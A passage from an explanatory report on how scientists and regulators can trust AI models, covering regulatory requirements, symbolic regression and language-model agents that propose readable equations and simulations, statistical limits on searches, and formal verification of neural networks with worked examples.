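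These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed requirements, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical effect until the rules defining those systems apply. The separate duty to tell people they are dealing with a chatbot kept its original date, but it does not require any output to be explained.

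Drug regulators put more weight on performance. The US Food and Drug Administration issued draft guidance in January 2025 for companies that use AI to support claims about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. A company first defines the question and the model's exact role in answering it. It then rates the risk, which depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how bad a wrong decision would be. In one of the agency's examples, a model alone is used to decide which patients can go without hospital monitoring after taking a drug with a potentially fatal side effect, so the risk is high and the company needs strong evidence. The agency wants to know how the model was built and tested, but the company may use a black box if the evidence is good enough for that use.

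Draft European rules for medicine factories, published in July 2025, would limit critical tasks to models that have stopped learning and always give the same output for the same input. Manufacturers would have to test these models on independent data and record which features contributed to each result, for instance with SHAP or heat maps. These records might reveal that a model rejects vials because of a reflection on the glass. But Arends and colleagues found that heat maps can differ between equally accurate networks, so an inspector should not take a sensible-looking map as evidence that the model is sound.

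Aviation regulators come closest to asking for proof. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance of March 2024 calls for "learning assurance", evidence that the data and the training process justify confidence in a model's performance, including on new inputs. Pilots and controllers must also receive explanations they can use in the time they have. The agency considers formal methods a possible form of evidence for a network's stability, and engineers have already verified some properties of small aircraft collision-avoidance networks.

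## Can an opaque AI write a scientific model that people can read?

The algorithms that produce risk scores and rule lists search a narrow family of models that people chose in advance. Scientists often need a model outside any such family, like a new equation or a simulation program. A large language model can propose either, even though nobody can follow how it does so. Scientists keep the equation or program, which runs without the AI.

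This strategy gives people a model they can read when they use it. A hydrologist who gets a strange flood forecast from an equation can trace it to one term, whether a person or an AI wrote that term. If people test the equation itself, the AI's opacity does not weaken the evidence, as with the conjecture about knots. But the hydrologist still does not know why the AI proposed this equation, or whether its search missed a better one.

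### Symbolic regression

In ordinary regression, an analyst decides on the form of an equation, such as a straight line, and a computer finds the numbers in it. In symbolic regression, the computer searches for the form as well. For example, it could search for the law of planetary motion that Johannes Kepler published in 1619. Let a be a planet's average distance from the Sun, in units of the Earth's distance, and let T be the time it takes to orbit, in years. The user gives the program these two numbers for the six planets Kepler knew, and a vocabulary to build formulas from, here a, constants, +, × and √.

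The program starts with random short expressions, such as √a and a + a. It fits any constants in them, compares their values with the six periods, and makes new expressions from the better ones. A mutation changes one symbol, for instance turning a + a into a × a. A crossover moves part of one expression into another. For example, replacing the second a in a × a with √a gives a × √a. PySR, a popular program, combines this evolutionary search with steps that simplify expressions and optimise their constants, as Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning to Design SR Solvers*.

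The table compares three of these expressions with a polynomial that has six constants. The program did not see Uranus.

| Planet | Period T | a | a × a | a × √a | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.241 | 0.387 | 0.150 | 0.241 | 0.241 |
| Venus | 0.615 | 0.723 | 0.523 | 0.615 | 0.615 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Mars | 1.881 | 1.524 | 2.323 | 1.881 | 1.881 |
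| Jupiter | 11.86 | 5.203 | 27.07 | 11.87 | 11.86 |
| Saturn | 29.45 | 9.537 | 90.95 | 29.45 | 29.45 |
| Average error, first six | | 37% | 69% | 0.04% | 0% |
| Number of symbols | | 1 | 3 | 4 | 21 |
| Uranus | 84.0 | 19.19 | 368 | 84.1 | −594 |

With six constants, a polynomial can pass exactly through any six points, so a program that looked only at error would choose it. Symbolic regression programs therefore also count symbols and keep the most accurate expression of each length. One way to choose among these is to minimise

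average error + λ × (number of symbols),

which is the same kind of penalty that CORELS applies to rule lists. If λ is 1 percentage point, a costs about 38, a × a costs 72, a × √a costs 4 and the polynomial costs 21. In fact a × √a wins for any λ between about 0.003 and 12 points, so the choice hardly depends on the penalty. Squaring both sides of T = a√a gives T² = a³, which is Kepler's law. It also gives nearly the right period for Uranus, a planet that nobody discovered until 1781, while the polynomial gives a period of minus 594 years.

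Most scientific data have more variables and more noise than this. The number of possible expressions grows exponentially with their length, so the program can try only a small fraction of them. The vocabulary also limits the search. Without √, the program could not have written a × √a and would have returned a clumsier approximation.

### Equations and programs from trained networks

When the data are too complicated for a direct search, researchers can train a neural network first and then look for a formula that describes part of it. In 2022 Pablo Lemos and colleagues trained a network on 30 years of movements of the Sun, the planets and their large moons. They then applied symbolic regression to the part of the network that computed the force between two bodies, which produced a formula equivalent to Newton's law of gravitation. The researchers had built Newton's second and third laws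 of motion into the network, so much of the physics came from their assumptions rather than the data.

In 2024 Eric Michaud and colleagues introduced MIPS, a method for turning trained neural networks into Python programs. They trained small networks that read their input one item at a time, on 62 tasks such as adding binary numbers. MIPS looks for a small number of distinct internal states in each network, labels them with whole numbers, and makes a table of how each state and input lead to the next state. It then searches for a formula that reproduces the table and writes it as Python code. MIPS solved 32 of the tasks, including 13 that the language model GPT-4 could not.

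Such a program is a completely faithful explanation of the network, so, as Afroogh and colleagues noted, people can read it instead. But a scientist who wants a model of the world only needs the program to match the measurements, even if it doesn't match the network. Much of the later work has therefore skipped matching a network and asked a language model to write the formula or program directly.

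### Language models that propose formulas

A language model can start from known science instead of random expressions. *SR-Scientist* (Xia, Sun and Liu, 2026) turns the model into an agent that writes code to analyse the data, submits an equation for scoring and revises it based on the score. In October 2026, researchers at Tsinghua University released SRHarness, which gives such an agent standard tools for fitting and evaluation, stores every candidate formula with the evidence for it, and controls when the search continues, branches or restarts.

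The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported the results in *清华大学AI4S研究新进展* (2026). On LSR-Transform, a set of physics equations rewritten in unusual forms, SRHarness recovered 94 per cent of the formulas using the inexpensive model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. SR-Scientist had recovered 62 per cent. When the researchers removed the scientific context and the meanings of the variables, SRHarness still recovered 73 per cent. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running the same model, recovered 21 per cent.

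The drop from 94 to 73 per cent suggests that the agent partly relies on recognising the subject. That is harmless when the science is familiar but could mislead the agent when it is new. *NewtonBench* (2025) tests agents on 324 tasks in which researchers systematically altered known physical laws, so an agent cannot succeed by reciting a textbook. In one task, a restoring force acts together with an unusual kind of friction. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) reports that PySR fitted the measurements well by adding a sine term with no counterpart in the system. Language models working alone used the textbook formula for a spring and missed the friction. LLM-AutoSciLab's own agent chose experiments to distinguish between rival formulas and found both terms, estimating a coefficient of ½ as 0.4915. This is a single illustrative case, but it shows how a numerical search and a language model can miss the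 same law in different ways.

The difference between SRHarness and Codex also shows how much the results depend on the software around the language model. Li and colleagues automatically tuned an agent's instructions and the order of its steps, and got accurate formulas 45 per cent more often than with the next-best method, without changing the language model. A scientist who receives one formula cannot tell what slightly different instructions would have produced, but can easily find out by repeating the search with other instructions and another language model. If these searches keep producing the same formula, it is less likely to be an accident of one search.

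### From laws to mechanisms

Kepler's law gives a planet's period without explaining it. Newton's mechanics explains the law and also covers comets, tides and falling stones. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes judging an equation's depth by criteria such as how many separate laws it unifies and whether it correctly predicts what would happen if conditions were different. Accuracy on held-out data does not measure these qualities.

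The Tsinghua group built a second benchmark, MechBench, that scores laws and mechanisms separately. The researchers took 16 families of known mechanisms from physics, chemistry, biology and materials science and altered them so that agents could not recite the answers. The agent gets measurements and some scientific background, and must return both the law that connects the measured quantities and the mechanism that produces that law. The benchmark scores the mechanism by checking whether it gives the right value for an internal quantity that the law does not determine.

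On a core set of 80 problems, Codex with the language model GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 28 laws (35 per cent) and 11 mechanisms (13.75 per cent), according to 机器之心. In 18 of the 28 problems where it found the law, it got the mechanism wrong. When the researchers gave it the correct law for every problem, it recovered 36 mechanisms. So finding the law was a large part of the difficulty, but the agent still failed to recover the mechanism in the other 44 problems.

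With the newer GPT-6 Astra, Codex recovered 58 laws and 38 mechanisms. That is more than three times as many mechanisms as with the previous model, so the earlier rate of 13.75 per cent does not establish a lasting limit of AI. The gap between laws and mechanisms was still wide on the hardest problems, which combined five alterations. On these, Codex recovered half of the laws and one eighth of the mechanisms.

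These agents failed even though the researchers had screened out problems in which another plausible mechanism would produce the same observations. Nobody does this screening for a working scientist. *The Dynamics of Discoverability* (2026) gives an example of two such mechanisms for a planet on a circular orbit of radius R. Gravity pulls the planet towards the Sun with a strength of Γ/r², where r is the distance between them and Γ is a constant. If a spring pulled it with a strength of Γr/R³ instead, the planet would follow the same path at the same speed, because both forces equal Γ/R² at r = R. At r = 2R, gravity would be a quarter as strong and the spring twice as strong, but a planet on this orbit never reaches that distance.

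As with the two genes that always switch on together, more data of the same kind would not help, but data from a second planet at another distance would. Planets on identical springs would all take the same time to orbit, and Kepler's data rule that out. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (2026) works through a similar example. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, argues that this ambiguity is normal in data with many indirect measurements. He considers language models especially risky because they tend to reduce many equally good explanations to one coherent account, so a user may not realise that the data allow others.

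Biochemists face this problem with reaction networks. Under mass action, the simplest rate law, a reaction's rate is proportional to the concentrations of the substances that react. Many reactions that depend on an enzyme instead follow the Michaelis–Menten law, in which the rate is Vs/(K + s), where s is the concentration and V and K are constants. When s is much smaller than K, this is nearly (V/K)s, which has the same form as mass action. *SysBio-SR* (2026) scored methods by F1, which is 1 if a method finds every real reaction and adds no false ones. The best method scored 0.50 on mass-action systems and 0.06 on Michaelis–Menten systems. The other two methods recovered no Michaelis–Menten reactions.

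Agents sometimes overlook evidence in their data. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026) gave agents data generated by mechanisms from published papers and asked them for a hypothesis in words. A separate language model then used only that hypothesis to predict whether a quantity would rise, fall or stay the same under new conditions. On hard tasks, the best agent's hypotheses led to the right answer 51 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for a correct description of the mechanism and 40 per cent for a description taken from a different task. Giving agents a summary of how the measurements varied between conditions raised their scores by 10 percentage points, although the summary contained no new data.

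### Programs as models

Many phenomena need more than a single formula. A simulation of the heart or a forest fire, for example, is a program that applies many rules step by step. In September 2025, researchers at Google described a system that writes scientific software for any task whose results a computer can score. A language model rewrites an existing program, and the system runs the new version and scores it. A tree search then chooses which version to rewrite next, usually one that scored well but sometimes one it has rarely tried. The system found 40 new methods for combining measurements of single cells that beat the best human-written methods on a public leaderboard. In a retrospective test, 14 of its programs predicted COVID-19 hospital admissions better than the combined forecast US health authorities use.

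People can read these programs, but some of them, including the best ones for a task on satellite images, train a neural network. That network is still a black box, like AIFS and Evo 2. To get a readable model, scientists have to ask for a program that computes the answer itself.

*Programmatic Discovery of Physical Dynamics* (Druga, December 2026) describes AutoSim, in which coding agents write a simulation of a physical system, run it, compare it with measurements and revise it. On 9 of 20 datasets, AutoSim's programs had the lowest median error at the end of the predicted run among the learned methods compared. Another method did better on the other 11, so a scientist may have to give up some accuracy to get a program. Druga also audited three of the programs by hand and identified the physical terms and numerical methods in each. This shows that a person can read these three programs,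 but it doesn't show that their terms match the real mechanism.

Scientists often have no exact test of whether a simulation is right. In *SimAuthor*, Wang, Piao and colleagues (2026) had language models write simulators of signals such as electrocardiograms and revise them by comparing the general pattern of the simulated signals with that of real ones. The resulting simulators also came closer to real recordings not used in the revisions, and they helped a separate classifier classify heart recordings unlike those in its training data.

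A program can also model the physics well but solve the equations badly. Yin (2026), in *Training Numerical Intelligence via Auto-Diagnosis and Skill Discovery*, had agents diagnose why a numerical method performed poorly before trying to improve it. On a model of power flow in a large grid, this reduced the average error by a factor of nearly 71, and the improvement carried over to grids with other layouts. People who audit a simulation therefore have to check its numerical methods as well as its equations.

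In Anthropic's *Teaching AI to build scientific models* (2026), Jakob Macke, Daniel Gedon and Stefan Wahl describe three steps where AI can help: constraining models, building them and interpreting them. Macke's group has worked on the first step for years. In a method he and colleagues published in 2020, scientists write a mechanistic model, for instance of a nerve cell, and run it with many parameter values. They then train a neural network to infer from the output which values could have produced it. Given a real recording, the network returns a range of values that fit, and scientists can check any of them by running the model. In a 31-parameter model of a circuit in the crab's stomach, very different values produced the same rhythm, which a single best fit would have hidden.

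### Programs too long to read

Agents can write far more code than anyone has time to read. Lie, Torben and colleagues (2026) report in *Talking to your simulator* that they used agents at the Norwegian research institute SINTEF to reorganise half a million lines of code and to build wildfire simulators from scratch in a single day. A careful reviewer who reads 200 lines an hour would need 2,500 hours to read the reorganised code, which is more than a year of full-time work.

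People write unreadable models too. Karpatne, Jia and Kumar (2024) point out in *Knowledge-guided Machine Learning* that models of water quality in lakes can have several hundred parameters that scientists must adjust for every lake. Some of the formulas in these models are hard to relate to any physical quantity. Many widely used research tools began as code that a small academic team wrote for one paper, according to OpenAI's *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, a summary of a July 2026 field report. These teams at least knew what they had meant to do, but when an agent writes the program, perhaps nobody has decided some of the details.

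*Agentic Scientific Simulation* (2026) explains that a description in ordinary language always leaves such details open. An engineer might ask for a simulation of water injected into porous rock without saying what happens at the edges of the region. Pressure builds up if the agent closes the edges, but the water escapes if it opens them. Both programs are physically valid, but they give different answers about whether the rock will crack. A useful test is to have a second agent rebuild the program from its written description alone. If the two programs disagree, the description is missing something that matters.

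Scientists can also test whether people can read a program by planting errors in it, such as a reversed sign or a missing term, and counting how many a competent reviewer finds. If reviewers miss most of them, nobody should call the program readable, however tidy it looks. Keeping the physical equations in a short file, separate from the code that loads data and draws graphs, also helps reviewers spend their time on the science. The 13 scientists Druga interviewed wanted to be able to track changes between versions, which spares them from rereading the whole program after every revision.

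### Searches that fit by chance

An agent that tries thousands of programs may find one that fits the test data by luck. Suppose a test has ten questions about whether a quantity will rise or fall. A program that guesses has a 1 in 1,024 chance of answering all ten correctly, so among 10,000 such programs, about ten will get a perfect score.

Statisticians can calculate how much allowance to make for this. Count a prediction as wrong if it misses the measured value by more than some fixed tolerance. If somebody tests m programs on n randomly chosen cases, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the observed error rate of every one of them lies within

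t = √( ln(2m/δ) / 2n )

of its true error rate. With 1,000 cases and δ = 0.05, t is 4.3 percentage points for a single program and 8.0 points for 10,000. A large search therefore does surprisingly little damage if the test set is big enough.

This holds only if the 10,000 programs were fixed before the test. An agent sees each program's score before it writes the next, so m has to include every program it could have written. For formulas of ten symbols from a vocabulary of ten, m is at most 10¹⁰, and t rises to 11.6 points. For programs of 1,000 symbols from a vocabulary of 100, t is over 150 points, which guarantees nothing because an error rate cannot exceed 100 per cent. Short formulas are therefore easier to trust statistically, as well as easier to read.

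For a long program, scientists need data that the agent has never used. If they keep another 1,000 cases out of the search and test only the final program on them, m is 1 again and t is back to 4.3 points, however long the program is. They can use those cases this way only once, because revising the program after seeing the result makes the cases part of the search.

Even a clean test of this kind covers only cases from the same source as the rest of the data. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) therefore scores a law's form separately from its predictions, and has a category for laws that predict well but have the wrong form. Outside a benchmark, nobody knows the right form, so scientists need an experiment for which the rival models predict different results, such as silencing gene A. They can also check whether a simulation conserves energy, and a machine can sometimes check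 whether an equation follows from accepted axioms. If the model being tested is a language model, the answer may also have been in its training data. Using measurements made after the model was trained avoids this problem, as long as the agent cannot look them up.

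## What can be proved about a trained neural network?

For many tasks, such as reading X-rays, scientists have no equation or short program that works as well as a neural network. They can still try to prove that the network has some of the properties they care about. This is possible because a trained network is a fixed mathematical function whose weights are known exactly, even if nobody understands their combined effect.

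To verify a network, an engineer specifies a region of inputs and a property that the output should have everywhere in that region. For a network that predicts wheat yield, the region might be every field with 100 to 800 mm of rain, and the property might be that the prediction stays between 0 and 10 tonnes per hectare. A program called a verifier then tries either to prove that the property holds throughout the region or to find a counterexample, a point where it fails. Testing can also find counterexamples, but no number of tests can cover every point.

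### Bounds and case splits

Consider a network with one input x and two units:

y = ReLU(2x − 1) + ReLU(1 − 2x).

Many networks use ReLU as the fixed curve in each unit. ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, and an engineer wants to prove that y is at most 1.5.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Both 2x − 1 and 1 − 2x lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU's output lies between 0 and 1, and their sum is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim, because it allows for both units outputting 1, which would require x to be 1 and 0 at once.

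The verifier can fix this by splitting the region at x = 0.5. In the lower half, 2x − 1 is never positive, so the first unit outputs 0 and the second outputs at most 1. In the upper half, the second unit outputs 0 and the first outputs at most 1. So y is at most 1 in both halves, which proves the claim for the whole region.

A better bound can make the split unnecessary. When z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Replacing each unit by its line gives

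y ≤ (2x − 1 + 1)/2 + (1 − 2x + 1)/2 = x + (1 − x) = 1.

The verifier has kept track of how each bound depends on x, so the two terms cancel. The leading verifiers propagate linear bounds like these. When the bounds are still too loose, they use a procedure called branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases, often by whether a particular unit is on or off, and tries again on each case. With 300 undecided units there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, far too many to examine, but good bounds usually settle large groups of cases at once.

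No known verifier can always determine in a reasonable time whether a ReLU network has a counterexample. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check, but finding one is as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. The reason is that a logic puzzle can be written as a network. Take the condition "A or B or not C", with a, b and c equal to 1 for true and 0 for false. The unit ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. Adding up one such unit for each condition gives an output that is 0 only when every condition holds. If inputs are limited to the range from 0 to 1, a second output can add up x − ReLU(2x − 1) over all of them, which is 0 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes both outputs 0. A verifier that could always find such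 an input or rule it out in a reasonable time would therefore solve every puzzle of this kind, which no known method does.

### From aircraft networks to the 2026 competition

Katz and colleagues tested their verifier on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that keeps unmanned aircraft from colliding. Engineers had trained 45 small networks to replace a very large table of advice. Each network has 300 ReLU units and five inputs describing the position, heading and speed of two aircraft. It scores each of five instructions, from "clear of conflict" to a sharp turn. One of the properties to be verified was that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead, 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and approaching.

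The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools have now answered all 186 standard questions about these networks, with a limit of less than two minutes per question. The property held in 139 cases and failed in 47, so attempts at proof can find faults as well as rule them out.

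Progress on larger networks is harder to summarise, because the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGG16, has 138 million parameters, but in some of the questions about it only one pixel can vary. For a set of networks with up to 68 million parameters and only five inputs, the best tools answered 20 of 21 questions. For two image classifiers with at most 3.8 million parameters and 3,072 inputs, the best tool answered 160 of 200, although the organisers of that test had removed the questions that a basic method could answer. Evo 2, the model of DNA sequences, has nearly 300 times as many parameters as VGG16.

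Researchers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but this lowers their accuracy. One such network in the competition sorts small photographs into ten classes. It classified 84 per cent of test images correctly, and for 66 per cent a verifier proved that the answer would stay correct if every colour value changed by up to 2 levels out of 255. When researchers trained the same design to withstand changes of up to 8 levels, it classified only 57 per cent correctly, and the verifier could prove that the answer would withstand changes of that size for 35 per cent. Ordinary networks classify more than 95 per cent of these photographs correctly.

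Verifiers contain bugs too. Eight of the 13 tools in the main part of the competition gave at least one wrong answer or invalid counterexample, and even the winner had one. When two tools give conflicting results, the organisers ask for the counterexample and run the network on it. They have no equally simple check when a tool reports that a property holds everywhere. Rounding can also change the answer for an input very close to the limit, because many verifiers use exact real arithmetic while the computer running the network rounds after every step.

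A team at Stony Brook University built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months by having Anthropic's Claude Code write it. The organisers found no wrong answers from it in the main part. That is a good record, but it is the kind of evidence that people collect about black boxes. Programs that solve logic puzzles already provide stronger evidence. *Automated Explanation Selection for Scientific Discovery* (Iser, 2024) explains that they print a proof of each negative answer, which separate, formally verified software then checks. The competition's organisers want to eventually require such proofs from network verifiers. People would then no longer need to trust the verifier, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

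### Certificates for controllers

A controller acts repeatedly, so engineers want to know where the system will end up after many steps. Bounding the network's output once is not enough to determine this. Engineers can instead use a Lyapunov function V, which is like height in a bowl. It is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else, and within some region V(x) ≤ c it decreases after every step.

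Suppose a platform is tilted by x degrees. Without control the tilt grows by half every second. A controller pushes back by x degrees, but its motor can manage at most 1 degree per second. The tilt one second later is

F(x) = 1.5x − clip(x),

where clip(x) is x limited to the range from −1 to 1. A small ReLU network can compute this exactly. Now suppose somebody proposes V(x) = |x| with c = 3. A verifier finds the counterexample x = 2.5, because the next tilt is 3.75 − 1 = 2.75 degrees, which is higher up the bowl. With c = 1.9 the certificate holds. Up to 1 degree, the controller halves the tilt at every step. Above that, 1.5x − 1 is less than x as long as x is less than 2. The proof gives the engineer the region in which the controller works, and the failed attempt shows that the motor is too weak outside it.

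Real systems have more dimensions, and nobody can guess V by looking. In 2019 Ya-Chien Chang, Nima Roohi and Sicun Gao trained a network to represent it. The training penalises every sampled state at which V fails to decrease:

loss = average of max(0, V(F(x)) − V(x) + m),

where m is a small safety margin. A checker then searches the whole region for a state that breaks one of the conditions. If it finds one, the researchers add that state to the training data and train again. If it proves that none exists, the certificate is valid. Training can adjust the controller at the same time, which may give a controller that is easier to certify.

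The 2026 competition included 12 certificates of a related type for control tasks with two to six state variables. Each certificate has to show that a system starting in a safe region never leaves it. Three tools settled all 12, proving six and finding counterexamples to the other six. The counterexamples show that a network trained to produce certificates can produce bad ones, so checking them is essential. Another test used a drone that moves in a vertical plane, with six state variables. To make the problem easier, the test's designers replaced the equations of flight with a small network trained to imitate them, so a proof about the network applies to the drone only as far as the two agree.

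Checking is also difficult near the target, because V and its decrease both shrink towards zero there, and even slightly loose bounds can fail to prove the decrease. Engineers therefore often leave a small area around the target out of the check. They can then prove that the system gets close to the target, but they need a separate argument that it stays close.

### Networks that replace physics solvers

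Solving the equations of a physical system can take hours, so scientists train networks to predict the solution instead. They want to know, without computing the true solution, how wrong the prediction can be.

They can often find out by putting the network's answer into the equation. Suppose the temperature difference u between a hot object and the room follows u′ = −ku, where u′ is the rate of change, and a network predicts û(t). The residual û′ + kû measures how badly the prediction violates the equation at each moment. If a verifier proves that the residual never exceeds R in size, and the prediction starts at the right temperature, then

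|û(t) − u(t)| ≤ (R/k)(1 − e^(−kt)).

With k = 0.5 per hour and R = 0.1 °C per hour, the prediction stays within 0.2 °C of the true value however long it runs. Birgit Hillebrecht and Benjamin Unger published similar error bounds for networks in 2022. In 2024 Francisco Eiras and colleagues extended bound propagation to a network's derivatives, which lets a verifier bound the residual over a whole region instead of at sampled points.

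The bound depends heavily on the physics. If the equation were u′ = +ku, differences would grow and the bound would become (R/k)(e^(kt) − 1). With the same numbers, it reaches about 29 °C after ten hours. Small errors in a weather forecast also grow with time, so a small proved residual would not give a useful bound on a forecast for next week.

In other problems the physics takes the form of constraints. Power grid operators repeatedly solve a large optimisation problem to decide how much each generator should produce, and a neural network can predict the answer faster. In one set of problems in the competition, the task is to determine whether such a prediction can break the grid's rules by more than a set tolerance while demand varies within a given range. For instance, the power flowing into each junction must equal the power flowing out, and no line may carry more than its limit. The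 designers built the formulas for these violations, including sines and cosines, into the network so that the verifier could bound them. A proof would show that the proposed settings are nearly feasible, but not that they are the cheapest.

### Sufficient explanations

Verifiers can also prove explanations. A sufficient explanation of a classification is a set of features that fixes the result whatever the other features do. Let x be the input, f(x) its class and X the region of inputs under consideration. A set S of features is sufficient if

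f(z) = f(x) for every z in X that agrees with x on all the features in S.

This is a claim about every point in a region, so a verifier can check it. A saliency map comes with no such claim.

The set of all features is always sufficient, so people look for small sets. Suppose a bank's model approves a loan if 4a + 2b + 2c is at least 4, where each feature lies between 0 and 1, and an applicant has a = b = c = 1. Feature a alone is sufficient, because it contributes 4. Features b and c together are also sufficient, and neither can be dropped from that pair. A program that removes features one at a time therefore ends with the pair if it removes a first, even though a alone is a smaller explanation.

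Removing features one at a time is nevertheless the usual method for ordinary networks. The program lets one more feature vary and uses the verifier to check whether the class can now change. If the verifier proves that it cannot, the feature stays free. Otherwise the program fixes the feature and adds it to the explanation. An image can need hundreds of these queries, and each can be very slow. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) describes a program that saves time by using the results of earlier queries. It first frees pixels in large groups and turns to single pixels when that stops working. It starts each proof from the case splits that settled the previous one. It also looks for counterexamples close to the most promising input from the last search, changing only the newly freed pixels. On networks with 20 and 100 units, the program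 was up to 13 and 16 times faster, respectively, than earlier methods.

On larger networks the verifier often runs out of time before deciding whether a pixel matters. Earlier methods put such pixels into the explanation. De Palma and colleagues label them unknown and let them keep varying in later queries, which makes it easier to find pixels that certainly matter. They tested this on a network with 230,000 units that reads handwritten digits, allowing each pixel's brightness to change by a quarter of its full range. For three test images, the average time fell from about four hours to 74 minutes. Of the 784 pixels in an image, the program found an actual change of class for about 207 and labeled another 249 unknown, so the explanation still covers more than half the picture. It is proved, but a person learns little from it without concentrating on the 207 pixels, which in one published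 example traced how the digit could turn into another.

Asking a narrower question can also save effort. A driver is in much more danger if a car reads a stop sign as a 60 km/h limit than if it reads the sign as "no passing". Most methods examine whichever wrong class is nearest. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that lets the user name the dangerous class. The program ranks the pixels by how strongly they push the network towards that class, then finds how many of the top-ranked pixels can change together, within a set limit, before the proof fails. The proof rules out only the named confusion, so the car might still read the sign as "no passing". The proof also does not cover changes to the other pixels.

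### Additive models and interactions

Small explanations are much easier to find when the model is a sum of curves, one for each feature. Bassan and colleagues first use a verifier to bound how far each curve can lower the total score. Suppose an applicant's score is 5 points above the limit, and changes in five features could lower it by at most 1, 1.5, 2, 4 and 6 points. The first three features can all vary, because together they lower the score by at most 4.5 points. Letting any four vary could lower it by 8.5 points or more. The smallest sufficient explanation therefore consists of the last two features.

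On a breast cancer dataset, their program took 36 seconds on average and found explanations with 4 features. Removing features one by one took more than ten minutes and left about 16 features. On home-equity loans their program was slower, at 318 seconds compared with 146 to 250, but its explanations had 5.6 features instead of 9 to 16. Bassan and colleagues also tried replacing each proof with 1,000 evenly spaced samples of the curve. This took about 7 seconds for home-equity loans and gave even shorter explanations, but only a quarter of them were sufficient, because the curve had low points between the samples.

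Additive models lose accuracy when features act together, as rain and fertiliser do. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) proved in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* that allowing interactions between even a small fixed number of features makes the smallest explanation as hard to find, in the worst case, as in an unrestricted network. How much freeing a feature can change the output then depends on which other features are free, so sorting the features no longer finds the smallest explanation.

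They found two ways around this. If the interactions fall into small separate groups, a program can treat each group as one component, and the easy method works again with some extra optimisation. The other way is to use a stricter test for whether an explanation is sufficient. Suppose a model adds one term for features 1 and 2 and another for features 2 and 3, and approves when the sum is not negative. With features 1 and 3 fixed, the terms are −2 and 3 when feature 2 is 0, and 3 and −2 when it is 1. The sum is 1 either way, so features 1 and 3 are sufficient for approval. The stricter test rejects this explanation because it lets feature 2 take a different value in each term, so the sum can be −2 − 2 = −4. An explanation that passes the stricter test is always sufficient, but it may include more features than necessary.

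When features interacted only in small groups, the method gave the smallest explanations on all nine datasets Refaeli and colleagues tried and was the fastest on seven. On German credit data, its explanations used 31 per cent of the features, compared with 55 to 66 per cent for the older methods, and took under four minutes instead of 27 to 51. The advantage shrinks as more features interact. On bicycle-hire data, a model with four-feature interactions was slightly more accurate than one with pairwise interactions, but the program had much more trouble finishing.

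A proved explanation is always true of the model, so Iser notes that if it contradicts what scientists already know, the error must be in the model. But Iser also calls such an explanation only a hypothesis about the world. For the network that predicted drug resistance from gene B, a verifier would prove that B alone is sufficient for the prediction, although gene A causes the resistance.

### Exact Shapley values

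Software normally estimates Shapley values from a sample of feature sets, so people cannot tell how much of a surprising value is sampling error. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) uses a verifier to compute guaranteed lower and upper bounds on each value, which tighten until they meet at the exact value.

The method works on many feature sets at once. In the wheat example, good rain adds 2 tonnes to the prediction without fertiliser and 4 tonnes with it. Suppose a verifier has proved only that rain always adds between 2 and 4 tonnes. The Shapley value is an average of these additions, so it must also lie between 2 and 4. The program then splits the feature sets into those with fertiliser and those without. Each group here contains only one set, so the bounds become exact, and the value is ½ × 4 + ½ × 2 = 3. With more features, the program keeps splitting the groups that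 contribute most to the remaining uncertainty. It can stop splitting a group once the verifier shows that the addition is constant within it.

The standard exact method, which goes through every feature set, was faster than Verified SHAP for up to about a million sets but ran out of memory beyond that. Verified SHAP computed exact values for a dataset with 2²⁵ sets, about 34 million. For a dataset with 60 features, or 2⁶⁰ sets, it took 13 seconds to bound each value to within 10 per cent of the network's output. It found no tight bounds on three other datasets with fewer than 60 features, so the number of features does not reliably predict difficulty. For an image divided into 64 squares, it computed the exact values in 34 seconds because the network's output was the same for many of the sets.

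Researchers can use exact values to test the faster estimates. But Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem applies to exact values too, so a farmer cannot tell from them whether a little more rain would raise the predicted yield. A verifier can check this directly by bounding the slope of the prediction over the relevant range of rainfall.

### Compact proofs

The verifiers described so far can be used without understanding how a network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues asked whether understanding a network makes it easier to prove things about it. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to return the largest number in a short list. They then tried to prove a lower limit on each network's accuracy over all possible lists.

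There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, lists of four numbers from 0 to 63. A proof by brute force runs the network on all of them. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how the network works, but it becomes infeasible for longer lists. By studying the weights, the researchers found that the networks pay more attention to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to most. This allows a shorter proof that doesn't treat every list separately. For a given largest number, the proof only has to bound how much attention the smaller numbers could draw away in the worst case and how much that could disturb the copying. A proof that uses only part of this structure has to check more combinations.

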